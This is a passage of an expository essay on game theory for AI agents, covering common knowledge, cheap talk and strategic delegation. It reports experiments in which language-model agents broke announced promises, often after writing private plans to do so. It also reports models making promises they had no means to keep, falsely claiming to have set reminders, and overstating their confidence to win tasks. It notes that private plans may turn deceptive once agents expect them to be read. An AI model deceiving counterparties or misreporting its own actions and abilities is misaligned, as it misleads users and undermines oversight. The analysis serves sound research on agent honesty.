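The result depends on the payoffs. If an agent lost only 1 point by ordering alone, the threshold would be one third, and both agents could order once the first message had arrived. The result also depends on the confirmations. If A's system sent a single message and B's system never sent confirmations, A would be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and the lack of a reply would not lower that confidence. If B orders whenever it receives the message, A averages 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 points by ordering.

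*Faulty Communication* finds that the failure persists with more realistic timing, and among larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But the argument is a doubtful forecast of behaviour. Few people would refuse to order after twenty confirmations, and language models that don't use backward induction might order too. Two such parties would succeed only because both stopped reasoning early, and a counterparty that relies on this could lose 3 points when it meets an agent that reasons further.

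### Near-certainty at every level

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, identified a kind of near-certainty that can take the place of common knowledge. Common knowledge can therefore be a useful concept in practice despite the email game, even though real agents are never completely certain. A player p-believes something if the player assigns it a probability of at least p. Something is common p-belief between two players if both p-believe it, both p-believe that they both do, and so on at every further level.

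To establish common p-belief, it is enough to find an event that both players p-believe has happened whenever it happens, and that makes both p-believe the fact in question. Nobody has to check infinitely many levels of belief one by one. Suppose a trading platform verifies what A's principal wants and sends each agent a notice, and each notice has an independent 1% chance of going missing. Whenever both notices arrive, each agent is 99% sure that the other has one too. The principal's wish is then common 0.99-belief, and each agent can order when it gets its notice, for an average of 1.95 points. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches the same conclusion for a mediator that informs both players symmetrically, provided that messages fail rarely enough. With the chain of confirmations, the principal's wish is never common p-belief for any p of one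 half or more, however many messages arrive.

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) shows that if the payoffs are common p-belief for a p close enough to 1, the players can still play any equilibrium in which each would lose by changing only its own action. How close p must be depends on the game. In the equilibrium of Chicken where A dares and B swerves, A needs to be at least 5/6 sure that B will swerve, and B needs to be at least 1/6 sure that A will dare. Common belief at 5/6, or about 83%, is therefore enough. The same figure works for the equilibrium where B dares and A swerves, so near-common knowledge of the payoffs, like common knowledge, does not determine which player gives way.

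The players must be nearly certain of all the levels together. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives an example with six equally likely states, in which a fact is true in states 1, 2 and 3. The true state is 3, but player B knows only that it is 1, 3 or 4. In states 1 and 3, player A believes the fact, and in states 3 and 4, A believes that B believes it. B therefore gives each of these statements about A a probability of two thirds, but gives only one third to both being true. Every chain of the form "B believes that A believes that B believes" holds at 60% or more, yet the fact is not common belief at 60%. Morris also shows that such chains can hold almost always, at a level arbitrarily close to 1, without the fact ever being common belief at a level just above one half.

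More information can also destroy common belief. In another of Morris's examples, two people with no private information are almost certain of something and have common belief in it. Once each learns a little about the true state, the common belief disappears, much as confirmations destroy it in the email game.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that Rubinstein's example reflects a general problem. Roughly, if several actions survive the kind of elimination used in the game of service quality, then for each of those actions and any level we choose, there is an agent whose beliefs nearly match the original agent's up to that level but for whom only that action survives. The proof assumes that players cannot rule out unusual types, such as an agent committed to daring. Both actions survive in Chicken, so two versions of B with nearly identical beliefs through fifty levels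 could be forced to choose different actions. This is compatible with Monderer and Samet's result, which requires near-certainty at every level, however high. A counterparty therefore gains more from finding a single event that makes all the levels likely at once than from confirming one more level.

### Announcements, specifications and copies

A public announcement is the most familiar event of this kind. A platform could put the same statement of both agents' objectives in both prompts and tell each agent that the other has received it. The announcement works less well if the platform tells buyers through one channel and sellers through another, or if one agent has lost the statement from a long record of messages and the other can't tell. Small failure rates do little harm, as the platform's notices in the ordering game show. But the announcement only makes it common knowledge what somebody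 said about an objective, and the speaker may have reasons to misstate it.

A published specification has a wider audience and lasts longer. Suppose B's developer publishes the payoffs from the contract version of Chicken as B's objective, and everyone in the market has read the document and knows that everyone else has. If training has instead given B an objective under which it always dares, A's trust in the document will lead it to insist on its own terms and crash. The text of the specification is common knowledge, but B's objective is not even mutual knowledge, because A is wrong about it. Wide publication makes this worse, because every other counterparty that trusts the document will make the same mistake.

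An imperfect specification can still be useful if few of the agents it covers depart from it. The evidence from language models is not reassuring. In the sharing game of Yadav and colleagues, o3 left many requests unanswered despite a written instruction to maximise the group's revenue.

A developer could instead publish what the agent will do, for example that it gives way to terms the other side cannot withdraw. A then doesn't need to know B's payoffs, which follows from Aumann and Brandenburger's opening observation. A can also catch a breach of the rule in a single encounter, whereas misstated payoffs are harder to catch because many different payoffs could explain the same behaviour. The developer's customers may object, because in Chicken an agent that always gives way gets them 1 point while their counterparties get 5.

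If A and B are copies of one model with the same instructions, and both know it, they may not need to announce their objectives. A can infer B's objective from its own and infer that B is doing the same, and so on through every level. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions. The inference also requires each copy to know its own objective. Aumann and Brandenburger can treat that as almost true by definition for the players in their theory, but a language model's account of its aims may not match the aims it acts on. Unless a copy can read the other's code, it also has to take someone's word that the two are the same.

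Even when all of this holds, copies may be hard to predict. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss an agent that plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. Its cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates and gets 3 points. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes. It cannot cause its copy to cooperate, so it defects and gets 1 point.

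The same disagreement arises in Chicken. If two copies always choose alike, swerving gives each of them 3 points and daring gives each −9, so an evidential agent swerves. A causal agent that expects its copy to swerve should dare, but its copy can reason in the same way. If the copies have no label such as "buyer" or "seller" to tell them apart, their only equilibrium is for each to dare one time in six, which gives each an average of about 2.67 points. An outsider who knew every payoff and knew that the agents were exact copies would still have to find out whether they reason evidentially or causally.

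## Whether an agent's announcements can be believed

Most counterparties have to rely on what the agent or its principal tells them. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it. A buyer's agent engages in cheap talk when it claims it can't go above $1.30 or promises to sign tomorrow.

Suppose B tells A, before they negotiate the contract, that it always dares. If A believes this, A will swerve. An ordinary B gets 5 points instead of the 1 it would get by giving way. A timid B, which always swerves, gets 3 instead of 1. A B that always dares gets 5 instead of −9. Every type of B gains if A believes the claim, so every type will make it, and A learns nothing. If A put the chance of an always-daring B at 10% beforehand, it should still put it at 10% afterwards.

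In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon uses the same problem to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Each government knows better than its opponent how strong it is and how much it is willing to risk. Sharing this information could prevent a war, but each side can get better terms by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon concludes that a convincing signal must expose the sender to enough risk or loss that a less determined state would not send it.

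In Chicken, B's sacrifice would have to be worth between 4 and 14 points for A to learn B's type from it. Suppose A will dare unless B publicly gives up something worth 6 points, such as by turning away another customer. An always-daring B would make the sacrifice, because it would end up with 5 − 6 = −1 instead of −9. An ordinary B would not, because it can get 1 point by giving way. A could therefore tell which type it faces by whether B makes the sacrifice. Cheap talk involves no such sacrifice, so A can learn from B's words only if different types of B want A to believe different things.

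### When interests partly agree

In Chicken, every type of B wants A to do the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the more common situation in which the speaker's wishes depend on what it knows but differ somewhat from the listener's.

Suppose B is a supplier's agent and knows what share θ of a full truckload A's shop can sell this week. A considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. B sends a message, and A then orders an amount y. Their utilities are

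- −(y − θ)² for A, which wants to order exactly what it can sell
- −(y − θ − b)² for B, which wants A to order b more than that

A and B both know the bias b. If b is 0.1 and A takes B's figures literally, B will add 0.1 to each of them. A will then learn to subtract 0.1, and B will respond by adding more, so A cannot rely on any precise figure that B reports.

A vaguer report can. Suppose B says only "low" or "high", and says "low" when θ is below some cut t. A then orders the average for each case, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". B will stick to this code only if it is indifferent between the two orders when θ is exactly t. Its preferred order at that point, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

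- t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = ½ − 2b

At a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and A orders 0.15 of a truckload after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A has to interpret "high" as anything above 30%, but the message still reduces A's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. Three messages would work only if the bias were below 1/12, or about 0.083, so B can use at most two at 0.1, but could use seven at 0.01. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the formula puts the cut at zero or below, and no message carries any information.

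A counterparty may therefore learn more from an agent that speaks in broad categories than from one that quotes exact figures. But to interpret either, it needs to know the agent's bias, which is part of the objective it is trying to learn. Communication can fail even when the bias is small, because there is always another equilibrium in which the agent's messages are meaningless and the counterparty ignores them.

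### Two tests for a message

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discuss two tests a listener can apply to a message. A message about what the speaker will do is self-committing if the speaker would want to do what it says once the listener believed it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, but not when it is false.

"I'll cooperate" fails the first test in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the speaker does better by defecting whatever the listener believes. If B tells A "I'll dare" in Chicken, the announcement passes the first test, because if A believes it and swerves, B gets 5 points for daring and only 3 for swerving. It fails the second test because B wants A to believe it even when B intends to swerve, since B then gets 3 points rather than 1.

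In the bulk order, each agent gets 2 points if both order, and an agent that orders alone loses 3. A's announcement "I'll order" passes both tests. B will order if it believes A, and A will then want to order too. If A intends to wait, it gets 0 points whatever B does, so it has no reason to mislead B.

A small change in the payoffs can make the message fail the second test. Suppose an agent that waits gets 1 point if the other orders, perhaps because the supplier then lowers its prices for everyone. If A were sure that B would order, A would still order too, because that earns it 2 points rather than 1. But A now wants B to order even when A intends to wait. An agent should now order only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do so. If A thinks B is 70% likely to order, A will therefore wait but still tell B that it is going to order.

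These tests assume that the speaker cares only about its payoffs. Because its developers trained it to be honest, a language model might keep a promise that fails both tests. It might also carelessly break a promise that passes both.

### Promises the model did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games with three to five players. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player does best by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

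The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. For every combination, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They instructed it to maximise its own payout, asked each question five times, and used the most common answer.

On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates partly depend on which announcements the models were assigned. In the Diner's game, half of the assigned announcements are "cheap", so an agent that ignored them and always ordered the expensive dish would break its word in half of the cases. In another game, each player can put 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pool and does best by contributing none. An agent that always contributed none would break 83% of its promises (five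 sixths). GPT-5's rates in the two games were 50% and 83%, so it apparently maximised its payout as instructed and ignored the announcements. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the token game, including those that lowered its score.

Models broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The lower rate is weak evidence that the models cared about the others, because the two kinds of opportunity arise mostly in different games.

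Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a promise assigned to it would probably break its own promises too. But a model might take a promise more seriously if it wrote the promise itself.

### Plans, announcements and actions

A second experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement, with the agents speaking in turn. After hearing all the announcements, each agent chose its action. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups whose agents all ran on the same model.

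| Game | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: players split the bill | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| Bar: going pays only if fewer than half go | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Fishing: nobody gets anything if the total catch is too large | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer: each loses 5 points unless someone gives up 1 | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Shared pool: each does best by contributing nothing | 26 | 20 | 88 |
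| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 | 0 | 25 |

No model was honest or dishonest throughout. Farrell and Rabin's tests explain part of the pattern. In the weakest-link game, "I'll put in full effort" is self-committing, because if the others also put in full effort, a player who reduces their effort by one step loses a point. Claude kept every announcement in this game, and its groups always got the best possible result. "I'll order the cheap dish" isn't self-committing, and GPT-5.2 typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

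A low rate of broken announcements doesn't necessarily mean the agents cooperated. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their announcements. In the second round, only 6% did, because they had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one and getting 2 points each.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was cheated. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one in nearly every round, which gave them almost 3 points each, the most the group could get. A counterparty that knew this habit could have ignored their announcements and predicted their orders almost perfectly.

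The results changed when different models played together. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude do not.

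That explanation doesn't fit the groups made up only of Llama agents, in which each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway. If the four other agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that a lone Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. So it did respond to the other agents, but perhaps to their past orders and not their announcements. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the reported gap reverses, though a swapped label may be the cause. The more modest lesson for a counterparty is that an agent's record with copies of itself may be a poor guide to how it will behave with a different model.

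### What a private plan shows

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, an agent that did so had nearly always written in its private plan that it would. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but they caution that the plan is also text generated by the model and may not reflect the process that produces the action.

For the three games with only two actions, their data also show how often the announcement and the plan each matched the final action. Each cell below gives the figure for the announcement first, then the figure for the plan.

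| Game | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 3 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 2 / 99 |
| Bar | 51 / 62 | 63 / 68 | 1 / 100 |
| Volunteer | 71 / 54 | 38 / 64 | 34 / 91 |

An agent's plan usually predicted its actions better than its announcement did, but in the volunteer game GPT-5.2's plans predicted its actions hardly better than a coin toss, and worse than its announcements did. An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, because it writes the plan before it hears from the other players and no longer needs to volunteer if one of them promises to. An agent that breaks its announcement in this game may therefore have changed its mind rather than lied.

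Even if a plan predicts the agent's action perfectly, the agent may not have had that intention before writing the plan. The software shows the agent its plan again when it makes its announcement and when it chooses its action, so the agent may follow the plan because it has just read it. The researchers also asked each agent to write down both what it intended to do and what it would say publicly, which hints that the two might differ.

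The earlier experiment, with assigned promises, seems to suggest instead that models break promises without planning to. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and rate how aware each one seemed of the breach. Most models usually showed little or no awareness, and the researchers concluded that they were mainly optimising their payoffs without reflection, not deceiving on purpose. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The later one asked for a plan that covered the announcement, while the earlier one asked for brief reasoning after an announcement that the model had never made. A brief explanation could easily leave out a breach that the model had in some way taken into account.

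A counterparty that can see an agent's plans should judge them like any other indicator, by checking how often they have matched the agent's actions in similar situations. The plans may become less reliable as evidence once the agent expects the counterparty to read them, because an agent that gains by misleading the counterparty in its announcements would then gain by misleading it in its plans too.

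### Steadier play without belief

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, report a more encouraging effect of talk. They had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. One of the games, Snowdrift, ranks the outcomes in the same order as Chicken, but a crash is only 1 point worse than swerving when the other player dares. A player should therefore swerve only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to dare.

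The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. In Snowdrift, the rate fell from 99.5% to 12.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 42.5% to 30.3% for Falcon 3 7B. With messages, the agents also cooperated more and earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and clearly increased it in five. In all five, the prompt described the game as a social or team situation.

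Agents that switch less aren't necessarily more predictable, as Lorè and colleagues point out. Without messages, 92% of Qwen's agents switched in every round, so a counterparty that noticed this could have predicted their next move with near certainty. The alternation was also strange, because Qwen did it even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. Messages may therefore have corrected a quirk of small models that stronger models don't have.

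Some of the steadying effect seems to come from having any text in the prompt, so the effect does not show that agents believed each other. The partner's latest message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 13 points compared with no message, and replacing it with unrelated text still lowered switching by 7 points. For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as the real message. Content did matter in other tests, but whether a selfish message made an agent steadier than a cooperative one depended on what the partner had just done.

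These findings are compatible with the high rates of broken promises. When all players lose if they fail to coordinate, they have little reason to mislead each other, and talk can help them settle on an outcome. But the same agents may break their word in a game where they gain by it. Honest talk also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. GPT-5.2 kept 85% of its announcements in the weakest-link game, but its agents averaged only 0.62 points out of a possible 5.

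In the contract version of Chicken, if B says it will swerve, A should dare only if B keeps such promises more than five sixths of the time (about 83%). Of the games in *When Agents Lie*, the bar and volunteer games are the closest to Chicken, because players usually want to do the opposite of what the others do. No model kept its announcements that often in either game. The highest rate was GPT-5.2's 71% in the volunteer game. These averages cover every kind of announcement, so the rate for concessions alone could be higher.

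Threats need much less credibility than concessions. If B says that it will dare, A should swerve even if B carries out only one such threat in five. B therefore has little to lose from being known to bluff, but its concessions would be useless if it were known to break them.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

An agent can also fail to keep a promise that it has no motive to break. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent has no means to keep. A chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow may have no scheduler, and may not run again until the user writes to it. An agent that promises a call from a colleague may have no way to contact one. Whether such a promise is empty depends on the tools the agent has when it makes the promise, so a counterparty that knows those tools doesn't have to guess the agent's motives.

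Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. They promised something impossible in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies, mainly because it usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked.

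GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. A comparison with human judgments suggests it was too strict with the open-weight models, but their failure rate is at least 31.5% even after a cautious correction. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the models failed on these about twice as often as on requests taken from real commands to voice assistants.

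Giving the models a scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8%. In some of the remaining failures, the model promised a reminder that it could have set but did not. Telling the models plainly what they could and couldn't do after replying cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions helped more, but also led the models to refuse reminders they could have set. The most effective remedy was to check each reply automatically and have the model rewrite it if it contained an empty promise.

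Asking the usual questions about incentives would not have revealed these failures. A support agent that promises a callback may be faithful to its objective of helping the customer, and the promise may pass both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. The customer would do better to ask for something that only a completed action could produce, such as a confirmation email from the scheduling system. The agent's word that it has set the reminder is not enough, since the failures included false claims of this kind.

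### Reported confidence

Agents also make claims about their own abilities, and a customer deciding whether to hire one may have little other evidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is.

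Suppose a task is worth 10 points to the user. Doing it herself costs 6 points and always works, for a net gain of 4. The agent charges 2 points whether or not it succeeds, so her expected net gain from delegating is 10p − 2, where p is the agent's chance of success. She should delegate if p is above 60%. Half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance.

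Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by a self-interested agent is never an equilibrium in their two-round game. The agent would like to report high confidence on every task, and only concern for its reputation restrains it. But if the user were certain that its reports were truthful, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report, since one in ten such tasks fails even when the report is honest. The agent could then exaggerate without losing her trust.

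Confident reports can still be useful if enough agents are honest. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest, and that a dishonest agent always reports high confidence. After a confident report, there is a 2/3 chance that the task is easy, so the agent's chance of success is about 67% and she should delegate. If she thought the chance of honesty was below 25%, she should do the task herself whatever the agent reported.

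An agent can also gain by reporting too little confidence. If it expects to fail, it can talk the user out of delegating so that she never sees the failure. In the model, this happens only if the user believes honest agents are a minority. A user who sees an agent turn down hard tasks therefore can't be sure it is being honest.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that ignorance of its own abilities could not explain any exaggeration. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that a self-interested agent would always exaggerate, the model did not always do so. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chance of success.

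Arghal and colleagues calculate that self-interested reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation in their two-round game. A user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerates could recover only 29% of that loss, by ignoring reports that don't justify delegating. She couldn't recover the rest because the agent gives the same report for tasks it can do and tasks it can't, so even a full understanding of its incentives wouldn't let her tell them apart. If every agent reported this way, she should delegate only if more than 64% of them were highly able.

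## Giving an agent an objective that differs from its principal's

A principal can gain by giving its agent an objective that the principal does not share, which economists call strategic delegation. A counterparty that distrusts an agent's announcements may therefore be wrong to infer the agent's objective from the principal's interests, for example by assuming that a firm's agent pursues profit because the firm wants profit. This inference can fail even if the firm has complete control over its agent. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea of strategic delegation to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. A player who hands the game over to an agent with irreversible instructions commits itself to those instructions.

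In the contract version of Chicken, suppose A's principal builds an agent for which daring is worth 11 extra points, so that it dares whatever it expects B's agent to do. If B's agent has its own principal's payoffs and can see how A's agent was built, it swerves. A's principal then gets 5 points and B's gets 1. A's principal gains even though the 11 extra points exist only in its agent's utility function. But if B's principal has built the same kind of agent, both agents dare and each principal gets −9.

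Delegation therefore makes the choice of agents a game of Chicken. Suppose both principals choose simultaneously between a daring agent and a faithful one, and that two faithful agents would each dare one time in six, earning each principal about 2.67 points on average. A principal should then build the faithful agent if it thinks the other is more than about 19% likely to build a daring one. A principal has an advantage if it can build its agent first and let the other side see it, because the other side then does best to build an agent that gives way.

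### Two firms choosing how much to produce

In markets, a much subtler change of objective can be enough. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 20 minus their total output. Each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's. If firm 2 makes q₂ units, firm 1's profit is (10 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (10 − q₂)/2. The same holds for firm 2, so in equilibrium each makes 10/3 units. The price is about 13.3, and each firm earns about 11.1.

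Now suppose firm 1's owner tells its agent to count only a share α of the firm's costs. The agent acts as if each unit cost 10α, so it chooses

- q₁ = (20 − 10α − q₂)/2

A smaller α makes it produce more, whatever it expects of firm 2. If firm 2's agent sees the instruction and still counts all its own costs, it cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from firm 1. Firm 1's owner can therefore treat firm 2's output as (10 − q₁)/2, which makes its real profit

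- q₁ × (10 − q₁)/2

This is highest at q₁ = 5, and the agent will choose 5 if it counts 75% of its costs. Firm 2 then makes 2.5 units. Firm 1 earns 12.5 and firm 2 earns 6.25. Firm 1 would have earned the same by choosing its output first and letting firm 2 respond, which economists call Stackelberg leadership. Scrimitore, in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, credits John Vickers with establishing this equivalence in 1985.

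Firm 2's owner can do the same. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both owners choose their instructions at the same time. In this example, each owner tells its agent to count 80% of costs. Each firm makes 4 units, the price falls to 12, and each firm earns 8. The table shows the two firms' profits, firm 1's first, if each owner can choose only between counting full costs and counting 80%.

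| | Firm 2's agent counts all costs | Firm 2's agent counts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's agent counts all costs** | 11.1, 11.1 | 7.1, 12.4 |
| **Firm 1's agent counts 80%** | 12.4, 7.1 | 8, 8 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with distorting an agent's objective in the place of defecting. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

A parts supplier that reasoned from the owners' interest in profit would expect each firm to make 3.33 units and would have too few parts when each made 4, even though neither agent had malfunctioned. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* treats a gap between an agent's preferences and its principal's as a failure of control, and it does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. When they do respond, a principal may create such a gap deliberately, and a low alignment score can be a sign that it chose its agent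 well.

### How far and in which direction

A counterparty that suspects such a distortion still has to work out its direction. Suppose the firms sell different versions of a product and compete on price. Each sells 20 units, minus 2 for every point of its own price, plus 1 for every point of its rival's, and has a cost of 10 per unit. If both agents pursue profit, each charges 13.33 and earns about 22.2. When a firm visibly intends to charge more, its rival charges more too, so each owner wants a less aggressive agent. Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, each owner tells its agent to count costs at about 104.5% of their actual level. The price rises to 13.64 and each firm earns about 23.1, so both owners gain at their customers' expense.

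The distortion disappears under monopoly, because a monopolist has no rival to influence and wants its agent to maximise profit. It also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. If ten firms shared the market in the quantity example, each would have its agent count about 91% of costs. Uncertainty about costs also reduces the distortion, because an agent that undercounts costs will respond badly when they turn out to be high. If each of the two firms had an equal and independent chance of a unit cost of 7 or 13, the owners would have their agents count about 85% of costs instead of 80%.

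A rigid instruction can protect a firm from its rival's delegation. If firm 1 orders its agent to make exactly 10/3 units, firm 2's instructions to its own agent can't change that output, so firm 2 can do no better than make 10/3 units itself. Each firm then earns 11.1. Fershtman and Judd point out that this works only if the owners know the market in advance. Usually they don't, so they need an agent that can respond to events, and such an agent can also respond to the instructions the rival gives its own agent.

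### Secret instructions

Strategic delegation works by changing what the rival does, so the rival has to know about it. Suppose both agents in the quantity example count 80% of costs, but neither firm can see the other's instructions. Firm 1's owner expects firm 2 to make 4 units regardless of firm 1's instructions. Firm 1's best response under its real costs is to make 3 units, which earns 9 instead of the 8 it would earn by making 4, so its owner tells the agent to count all costs. Firm 2's owner has the same reason to do so. Only the original outcome, in which each firm makes 10/3 units, leaves neither owner with a reason to change the instructions.

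Secrecy matters less in chicken than in the quantity game in one respect. If B swerves because it believes that A always dares, a faithful A would dare too, so A's principal has no reason to restore its agent's real payoffs. In the quantity game, an owner would want to go back on its claim even if its rival believed it. But in chicken, the claim alone gives B no reason to believe that A always dares, since a principal with a faithful agent would make the same claim.

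Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract outsiders can't see cannot commit an agent if it is common knowledge that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, as Katz expects they typically will, terms that the principal included only to manage its agent may also commit the agent towards outsiders. For example, a firm that can't observe how hard its salespeople work may pay them by commission. A rival that knows this can expect the salespeople to push for volume, even without seeing their contracts.

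Something similar may hold for AI agents. If developers can easily measure whether an agent closed a deal but can hardly measure whether the deal was good, a counterparty might reasonably expect agents to be too eager to close. That expectation would rest on how developers generally train agents, which a single principal can't secretly reverse as easily as it can edit a prompt.

### Instructions seen through noise

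In most real cases, the agent's objective is neither fully visible nor fully secret. A rival may have seen a leaked prompt, or a published one that is out of date. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight chance of error in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use a simple version in which a leader chooses a large or a moderate output and a follower responds with a small or a moderate one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

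| | Follower: small | Follower: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader: moderate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower wants to choose small if the leader chooses large, and moderate if the leader chooses moderate. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses large and gets a payoff of 2.

Now suppose the follower gets the wrong report 1% of the time. If it is certain that the leader chooses large, it will dismiss a report of "moderate" as an error and answer with small. The leader can then switch to moderate and get 3, so the follower's certainty is unfounded. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to choose moderate and get 1. The same reasoning applies to an agent's instructions. A rival that is certain firm 1's agent counts 75% of costs will ignore a memo suggesting otherwise, so firm 1 is free to actually give its agent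 the instructions in that memo.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses large 99% of the time and moderate 1% of the time. Because the leader sometimes does choose moderate, the follower has a reason to take a report of "moderate" seriously. Such a report is equally likely to be true or an error, so the follower is indifferent and can answer it with moderate 51% of the time, just enough to deter the leader from switching away from large more often. The leader averages about 1.99 points, almost as much as with perfect observation.

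Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium, and their combined theory selects the one close to the leader's preferred outcome. Oechssler and Schlag instead modelled populations that gradually learn or imitate what works. In most of their models, play can settle on moderate outputs, and in many typical cases it always does. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) covers games with more players. It shows that, apart from games with special coincidences in the payoffs, a little noise barely changes at least one of the outcomes of perfect observation.

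People in a laboratory mostly behaved as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time and 20 leaders in each version. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the large output rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Without noise, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. The noise came from drawing numbered chips out of an urn, and everyone knew the odds. But the experiment does not show how people would respond to the different kind of error that arises when a principal can influence what its rivals see.

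Even perfectly accurate information may go unread. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader has the same effect on equilibrium payoffs as making observation impossible. A follower that is certain what the leader has chosen has no reason to look, and a leader that knows nobody will look has no reason to keep its commitment. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, describes a contest in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and one equilibrium with randomising preserves the full value of commitment. A long specification of an agent's objective is free to download but takes effort to read and check, so its publisher may get little commitment from it if rivals only skim it.

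### Changing the instructions afterwards

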